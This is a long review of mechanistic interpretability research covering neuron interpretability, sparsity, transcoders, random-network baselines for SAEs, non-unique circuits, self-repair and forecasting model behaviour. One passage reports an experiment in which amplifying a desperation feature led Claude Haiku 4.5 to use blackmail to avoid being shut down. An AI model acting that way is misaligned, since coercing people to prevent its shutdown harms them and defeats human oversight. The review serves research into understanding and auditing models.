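*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) was an early test of whether scale makes units easier for people to understand. It used more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine image models. People saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Units were no easier to understand in models with more weights or more training images. None of the models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest ones seemed harder.

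Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. It is in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the network with the cat-and-car neuron. In this circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now thinks this was a mistake, because no later neuron reads that combination.

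Cammarata blames the messy later layers of InceptionV1 on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. When researchers first studied its last layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. The smaller ones used coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If this holds generally, we could use a small network's neurons to predict roughly which subjects a larger network's neurons cover, but not how finely it divides them.

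Neither work suggests that size alone makes image models harder to understand. They differ over newer designs. People in the 2023 study found these no easier to understand, but Cammarata credits design changes with making the neurons clean. Repeating the human test on the retrained networks would help to settle this, because people have to predict a neuron's responses to new images, which is harder than finding a theme in the images that activate it most strongly.

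### The claim that language models are "already clean"

Cammarata's October 2026 essay extends the argument to language models. Cammarata calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis. It also comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability and would benefit if networks turned out to be readable.

The main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4 per cent had no explanation yet.

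These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A rater who looked only at the strong activations would count one job, but might count several after looking at the weaker ones. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the numbers as precise.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns close to its old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

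According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both. But a determined reader can find a link between almost any two things, so the V-shape explanation improves on "cats and cars" only if it predicts something new, such as a strong response to V shapes on other objects.

The same summary includes sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata may be measuring different things. Correctly labelling every neuron would not explain how the neurons together produce an answer, and Hilton's 432-weight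 network shows how hard that can be to work out.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. Each feed-forward layer in this model consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

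The paper lists three results that would have counted against neurons being understandable: single neurons rarely have an identifiable role, they respond strongly to too many different things for a short description to cover, or their descriptions are too vague to predict when they fire.

The researchers first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, which raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. In a model with a loss of 2, that would be an increase of 0.058, about half the gap between the two large models that Fahim and Karim compared. So the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations account for most of the experts' effect on the loss, at least on average.

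Next, they traced what drives each neuron and which later parts of the network use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the great majority of their effect, but some really were polysemantic.

AI agents experimented on a neuron and described its behaviour in words. To test the description, a judge model worked from those words alone, and it could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy comparison, because a passage about the Titanic, for example, is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about another shipwreck.

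In the harder simulation test, the judge used the descriptions to predict the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predicted values could undo. For strong activations, they undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond the inputs they came from.

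These are all predictions about a neuron's activation, though, and predicting that is still far from predicting the model's behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the field's original purpose was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, so researchers' choice of test prompts matters. A neuron's description might be accurate on ordinary text but fail on the unusual prompts that cause trouble.

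### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep, instead of fixing how many neurons to remove.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

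| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the test itself, because larger models usually have a lower loss, which makes a 2.9 per cent rise in loss a stricter limit. The allowed rise is 0.087 for a loss of 3 and 0.058 for a loss of 2. This difference is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase, though. Even if every neuron in a large model had a clear description, fully explaining one token would take far more descriptions than in a small model.

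inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent of neurons kept was somewhat flattering. Tigges and colleagues left alone the shared expert, a block that processes every token. With its neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent under Goodfire's rule, or 12 per cent if all the neurons compete on equal terms. And in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The same may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

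These counts measure how many neurons a model needs to preserve nearly everything it does, but a single behaviour can depend on far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. However, roles that are clear in small models can be less distinct in larger ones. Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found sets of neurons in smaller models that indicate ranges of positions in the text, while larger models handled position less explicitly.

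An independent test of Cammarata's 90 per cent figure would have to label neurons as well as count them. By late November, inneratom-ai had announced such a study but not yet published it.

### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

If neurons are already good units for understanding a model, learned features should match them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for such matches in 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion weights. A transcoder feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a feature a "neuron feature" if both directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron.

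Neuron features were a minority of the features in each transcoder but accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, their share of features rose from 5.9 per cent at 1 billion weights to 37.1 per cent at 27 billion, and their share of activations rose from 57.9 to 82.8 per cent. Larger models have more neurons, while the transcoders stayed the same size, so neurons could account for more of each transcoder's features. This is a simpler explanation for the rise in their share of features than neurons becoming cleaner with size.

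A better reason to take neuron features seriously is that most of them reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder. A feature that depends on the transcoder's random start is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. In the largest pair, with about a million features each, roughly nine in ten neuron features had a close match in the other transcoder, compared with about one in a hundred of the remaining features.

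The transcoders did find some concepts that no neuron represented. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase about three-quarters of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when strongly active, but clearly harder across their full range of activations. That fits the Goodfire results, which are also best for strong activations.

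Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests that a neuron's output can be simpler than its input. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, to the running sum. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes "John" both times. An existing automated description of when this neuron fires did not include the name. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

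So a neuron can activate for several unrelated concepts and still have a predictable effect. For practical use, how neurons compare with other methods matters more. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Good scores from untrained networks

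In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability is prone to false positives, because several of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis falsely identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

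Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, made copies with random weights of the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on both the originals and the copies. A language model then described each of 100 features from every SAE, and a model used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature.

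Trained networks and their random copies scored similarly in many settings. The random copies scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, so the score was least informative for large models, where researchers most need it. A control that replaced every token with fresh noise scored close to chance, which shows that the test can give a low score.

The likely reason is that a random network still turns each token into its own recognisable pattern. An SAE can then find a feature that fires only on one word, such as "bank", and a description of that feature will be accurate even though the feature reflects nothing the network learned.

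Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random copies. So SAEs find something different in trained networks, but the usual score barely reflects the difference.

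Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 invented features, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. Each activation had 100 entries and about 20 active features, and some features were active much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is a problem for anyone searching for a rare behaviour, because SAEs are most likely to miss the features involved in it.

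They also compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with three versions that kept part of the SAE random. In the first, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the conditions that activated each feature were random. In the third, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
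|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activation | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are less random than they sound, because the rest of the SAE still learns. Even a direction that must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value r can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction t at right angles to r, by becoming 0.8r + 0.6t. Some of the partly random SAEs may therefore have learned real features.

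The two studies show that a high score does not prove that a feature reflects what the model learned, much as some re-randomised layers had an alpha in the good range. They do not show how many features in a typical SAE reflect what the model learned. The same doubt applies to Goodfire's 95 per cent accuracy against random text, since neurons in an untrained network also respond to particular tokens. The simulation result is less vulnerable to this doubt because it measures the effect on the model's predictions, and an untrained network has no good predictions to damage.

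### Similar features with different effects

Even an accurate description of when a feature is active may not predict what happens when someone changes it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes from May, describes two features, A and B, that are active when a model is asked "What is the color of grass?" Both features activate most strongly on passages about green and directly raise the logits of tokens related to green. Yet suppressing B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing A changes nothing.

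The researchers could tell features A and B apart by looking at which later features each one connects to. They ranked these connections by the weights between the features, adjusted for how often the features are active together. Feature A connects mainly to features for hex codes, the six-character codes for colours on web pages. Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output the word "green". These connections suggest that A should matter when the model answers a question about hex codes. The researchers tested this by asking for the hex value of green while suppressing A, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

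Features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one of the candidate features had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that one made the model resort to blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect.

To test the idea more systematically, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar features, of which only one in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information about them. The score was

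(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the passages that activate each feature most, the score was 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the tokens that each feature raises directly gave 0.446. Adding the downstream connections as well brought it down to 0.355. In a group of five, that puts the correct feature at position 2.4 on average, compared with 2.8 from the passages alone and 3 from guessing.

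The note directly measures how much structural information helps, and it finds a modest gain. It tested only ten groups, and each contained exactly one feature that worked, which gave the model doing the ranking an advantage that an auditor would lack. The note also does not compare models of different sizes, so it is unknown whether downstream connections become more or less informative as models grow.

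## Whether a circuit is the only explanation of a behaviour

Ablation and patching can show that a circuit reproduces a behaviour, but another circuit in the same network may pass the same tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one value for each of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. If several explanations pass but imply different behaviour on new inputs, a researcher who has found only one may predict the wrong behaviour.

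### Many explanations of one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

Explaining a circuit also means working out which logical operation each neuron performs. XOR can be described as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". A single neuron can also have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count anything above 0.3 as "true", and "A and B" if we raise the cut-off to 0.7. Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons have readings that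 fit it. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 such readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for neurons that carry it out. They tested each candidate match by changing the neurons' activations and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each, so this test did not single out one explanation either.

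The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. In other networks trained on simple logical operations, the median number found by the circuit-first method rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. These counts exclude the largest circuits, so the true numbers are higher. But the count fell when a network had to learn several operations at once, presumably because it had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also have far more to learn, so these results are hard to extrapolate to them.

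All 45,500 explanations give the same outputs for XOR's four possible inputs. They differ in the inner steps, and therefore in what they predict for some interventions. For example, if a neuron belongs to one circuit but not to another, only the first circuit gives a reason to expect that ablating the neuron will change the network's output.

### Why ablation can make an important part look unimportant

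In language models, other components often make up for part of what an ablation removes, which researchers call self-repair. The team that first described GPT-2's circuit for IOI (working out that John gave the drink to Mary) found backup name-mover heads, which do little until the main ones are ablated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer could make another compensate. This surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, which might have taught the models to cope with missing parts.

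Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the correct token. When a researcher ablates it, later components add 2 more than before, so the logit falls by only 1. The ablation makes the head seem a third as important as its direct contribution suggests. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares these two quantities for individual heads and finds this kind of compensation, called self-repair, in models of different sizes and families, especially in later layers, though it is usually incomplete.

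At least some of this compensation is a side effect of what components normally do. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head lowers that word's logit. Suppose an earlier head adds 3 to the logit and head 10.7 subtracts 1. Ablating the earlier head also stops the suppression, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. Copy suppression explained 39 per cent of self-repair in one narrow task.

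Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works like this. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons, using a dose λ that is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is neutral, and −1 when it matches the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer, and found that this was roughly

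E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. (The first constant can differ between true and false statements.) If own is 0 and γ is −1, the component works against the correct answer by 1 in normal operation, has no effect when the signal is neutral, and supports the answer by 1 when the signal is reversed. An ablation makes it look as if the component has come to the rescue, but it has only stopped pushing the other way.

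Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and for 52 of them it was negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at two intermediate doses fairly well. This dependence on dose helps explain why earlier measurements of self-repair looked noisy. Replacing an activation with zero or an average gives a dose that the experimenter doesn't choose and that varies from prompt to prompt.

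If this account is right, self-repair can be predicted from structure. Components whose incoming weights were more closely aligned with the signal tended to have a larger γ, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the weights did not predict whether γ was positive or negative, and they correlated with a component's ordinary effect about as well as with γ. The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth.

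### Different circuits for the same task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They searched for which of about 32,500 connections to keep, with a penalty for reusing connections from circuits already found. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name in every IOI sentence when run alone. The two shared only 96 connections, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

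Only 11 connections appeared in every circuit found by the 20 searches. The researchers narrowed these down to a chain of three, running from the input through the first feed-forward block and head 10.7 to the output. This chain alone gave the right name 86.7 per cent of the time.

Copy suppression may explain how such a tiny circuit can work. The chain supplies head 10.7 with values but nothing to guide its queries and keys, so the head probably attends to every word about equally. In the sentence about John and Mary, John appears twice and Mary once. A head that suppresses each word in proportion to how often it appears would lower John's logit more, leaving Mary's higher.

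The three connections also show how testing parts one at a time can mislead. Cutting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31 per cent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has many equally good circuits, all active in normal operation, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Their search only required a circuit to make the right name more probable than the wrong one, which many different circuits could do. With a different search method, a stricter requirement ruled out some of this variety. The lowest overlap between IOI circuits was 6 per cent when the search targeted the right answer, but 34 per cent when circuits had to match the model's full output probabilities.

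Removing either of the two large circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, even though more than 90 per cent of the other circuit's connections were still in place. The search favours circuits whose removal has this effect. The two circuits are therefore not independent spare copies, and each supports the same correct prediction, that removing it lowers accuracy.

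### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Two papers from 2026 give opposite answers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published in June, tests the five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights on copying, the task that induction heads perform. The test uses repeated sequences of unrelated words. For each model, the researchers extracted circuits using words from four frequency ranges and from a mixture of all four, with three samples of each, for a total of 75 circuits across the five models.

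Circuits were less reproducible in larger models. Circuits from the same frequency range shared 79 per cent of their connections in the smallest model and 38 per cent in the largest, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits from different ranges overlapped only slightly less, so most of the variation came from repeating the extraction on a new sample.

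To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one condition. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the added connections came from and by 73 points on the others, so the added connections were hardly specific to one kind of word. In every model with more than 70 million weights, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

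The method can detect different mechanisms when they exist. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

But the copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted with rarer words were right on 92 per cent of tests with more common words, while circuits extracted with more common words were right on only 72 per cent of tests with rarer ones. The full model scored about 96 per cent on the rarer words, so a forecast based on a common-word circuit would have been much too low. The paper attributes this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

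In the opposing paper, *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether circuits can serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. If they can, two competent analysts studying the same system should reach compatible conclusions. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings on IOI in GPT-2 small, varying the search objective, the type of ablation and the measure of success, among other things. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

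A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible for the behaviour and how many components were involved. Two combinations of settings gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. In the most common statement, which came from 41 per cent of the circuits, early layers were mainly responsible. In the next most common, from 28 per cent, late layers were. When Mahale compared only the layers, and only between circuits of equal size, the statements still differed in 27 per cent of pairs. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figure was 38 per cent.

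Mahale then checked whether the circuits were right and wrong on the same examples. Two accurate circuits agree often just by being accurate, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits that are each right on 90 per cent of examples, with unrelated errors, agree on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and have a κ of 0. If they are always right and wrong on the same examples, κ is 1. Mahale's circuits had a κ of 0.015, and Mahale concludes from this that they are not interchangeable.

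| | June paper | August paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 70 million to 1.4 billion weights | Small GPT-2 |
| Task | Copying | IOI |
| What varied | Word frequency and sample | Analysis settings and prompts |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 80 to 97% (without the smallest model) | 51 to 95%, depending on circuit size |
| Agreement on individual examples | 78 to 93% (without the smallest model) | 60% |
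| κ | About 0 to 0.27 | 0.015 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the quality of the circuits. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and circuits at the lower end of the accuracy range were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two names. Two circuits that perform at chance will have a κ near 0, but their disagreement is not a conflict between two good explanations. The June paper used one search method and chose its settings so that the circuits kept most of the model's accuracy.

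Circuit quality can't be the whole explanation, because κ stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's larger and more accurate circuits. The results also differ because the two papers define "interchangeable" differently. In the June paper, it means that one circuit's connections also raise average accuracy on other inputs, and in the August paper, it means that circuits succeed and fail on the same examples. By the August standard, the June circuits aren't very interchangeable either, since their κ is at most 0.27. Both sets of results would make sense if accurate circuits share the main mechanism but each omits different details, and so makes different mistakes. The differences in model and task may also matter. Mahale has planned a similar analysis on Pythia-160M, one of the models in the June paper.

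### Every subset of twelve neurons

A language model has too many circuits to check one by one, but the neurons in a small group can be checked that way. Cammarata's essay describes removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The example doesn't show whether all 18 were needed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated this question for similar groups in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

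The models answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the full question's answer ("Scar"). Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

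Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the correct answer's logit was only slightly higher than the wrong one's. Separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases where this lead was less than 4, compared with 4 of 13 where it was larger. A larger lead takes more neurons to reverse, which would produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons are enough to reverse it, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine must overlap. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of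 the data, and the cases with small leads came from different questions and models than those with large leads.

The effects were still predictable even though the circuit was not unique. Within a group, the summed effects of single neurons, reduced by about a fifth, accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the variation between subsets. The ranking of subsets by strength also stayed almost the same when Yavuz rephrased the question. The same neurons had much less effect on other questions.

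A separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without containing the information it seems to contain. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But copying in the chosen neurons' values from questions about other countries changed nothing, because these values hardly varied between questions. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they identified the city.

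### When non-uniqueness harms a prediction

Predictions from a circuit may be unreliable because researchers can test the circuit on only some inputs. Several circuits may pass the same tests but behave differently on other inputs. In that case, passing the tests gives no reason to trust one circuit's predictions over another's.

The three-connection circuit in GPT-2 illustrates the risk. Suppose a story mentions Mary three times and John twice, and ends with John giving her a drink. If the circuit works by suppressing the more frequent name, it should wrongly choose John as the recipient. A larger circuit that tracks who is giving the drink could still choose Mary. Both would do well on the standard sentences, which always repeat the giver's name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites two real cases. In one study, the published IOI circuit failed on some harmless inputs, and in another it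 kept working on prompts where its supposed algorithm should have failed.

But this argument applies only where the circuits disagree. If every circuit that passes the tests gives the same output on a new input, a researcher can predict that output without knowing which circuit is right. Méloux and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that people who want only prediction or control may not need a unique explanation. They compare this to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Physicists can prove that these formulations always agree, but researchers have to check whether circuits agree case by case.

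Researchers could therefore extract several circuits and compare their predictions on each new input. If the predictions differ, the tests so far do not settle the answer. Agreement would be reassuring, but less so if all the circuits came from the same method and similar prompts, because they could all be missing the same thing. The results on copying suggest that circuits will agree more often about a model's usual behaviour than about its individual mistakes.

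Non-uniqueness most undermines predictions that a behaviour will not occur. Suppose a developer finds a circuit for an unwanted behaviour, disables part of it and concludes that the model can no longer behave that way. The conclusion is wrong if even one other circuit can still produce the behaviour. Chen and colleagues treated the two possible orders of the names in IOI as separate tasks, and their search found accurate alternative circuits for each order without any of the three core connections. If the search had failed, alternatives could still have existed, because these methods do not check every circuit. Yavuz could check every subset of 12 neurons, but each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets, and a group of 40 has about a trillion.

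## Forecasting behaviour on new inputs from internal structure

The most direct way to test whether a network's structure predicts its behaviour is to study the network on familiar inputs and write down what it will do on different ones before running it on them. This reflects how models are used, because users give them inputs that their developers never tried. Ablating part of a circuit instead tests a prediction about an intervention that users don't make. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability should produce predictions about new inputs, so that developers can find those likely to cause trouble before they release a model.

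Rival explanations of a neuron, like rival circuits, may make different predictions only on new inputs. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose masculine forms. It could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's gender, which would not. Both explanations fit every sentence in the training data, so only a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would distinguish them.

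### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, deliberately created such an ambiguity. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, meaning that no bracket closed before it had opened. Every false string had unequal numbers and so could not be properly nested. A model could therefore label all the training examples correctly either by counting the brackets or by checking how they nest.

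The string "())(()" separates the two rules. It has three brackets of each kind, so the counting rule makes it true. But two brackets have closed by the third symbol and only one has opened, so the nesting rule makes it false. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols, counting requires only that o and c are equal at the end of the string. Nesting also requires

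o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j

In "())(()", the difference o(j) − c(j) runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, and the −1 breaks the nesting rule.

The models had one to three layers and between 53,000 and 153,000 weights. Li and colleagues varied the number of attention heads, the strength of weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Every model was right on at least 99 per cent of familiar strings. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings that, like "())(()", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were incorrectly nested. Sixty-six models labelled all of them true, as the counting rule implies, and 28 labelled at least 90 per cent of them false, as the nesting rule implies. Most of the others fell in between. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule, and two-layer models learned it most often.

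### Reading the rule from attention patterns

To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at where its heads attend from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They call a symbol a violation if, up to and including that symbol, more brackets have closed than opened. In "())(()", only the third symbol is a violation. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other symbol, or if it gives every violation less. Li and colleagues counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the relevant familiar strings.

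Models with a hierarchical head were predicted to follow the nesting rule on new strings. A model counted as following the rule if it labelled more than half of the new strings false. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head did so, but about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head. Finding a hierarchical head is therefore strong evidence that a model follows the nesting rule, while finding none is weak evidence that it doesn't.

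A forecaster who knew only how each model was trained might have done as well, so Li and colleagues measured the improvement over that baseline. The table gives each forecast's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
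|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A forecaster who has already tested other models with the same settings does not need to examine the new model's internal structure. When the combination of depth and weight decay is unfamiliar, the settings are almost useless for prediction, but the attention patterns still help. Developers of large models are usually closer to the unfamiliar case, because they rarely have dozens of earlier models with the same design. However, the unfamiliar combinations in this test were still within the same range of one to three layers.

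The five attention statistics are generic measures, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None is specific to nesting, yet they predicted slightly better than the heads that a person can interpret. To use them, Li and colleagues had to fit a classifier to 150 models whose behaviour they already knew. The hierarchical head needs no such fitting, which helps anyone assessing a single model. But the researchers knew which pattern to look for because they knew the two candidate rules in advance.

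### A leftover rule that appears only on new strings

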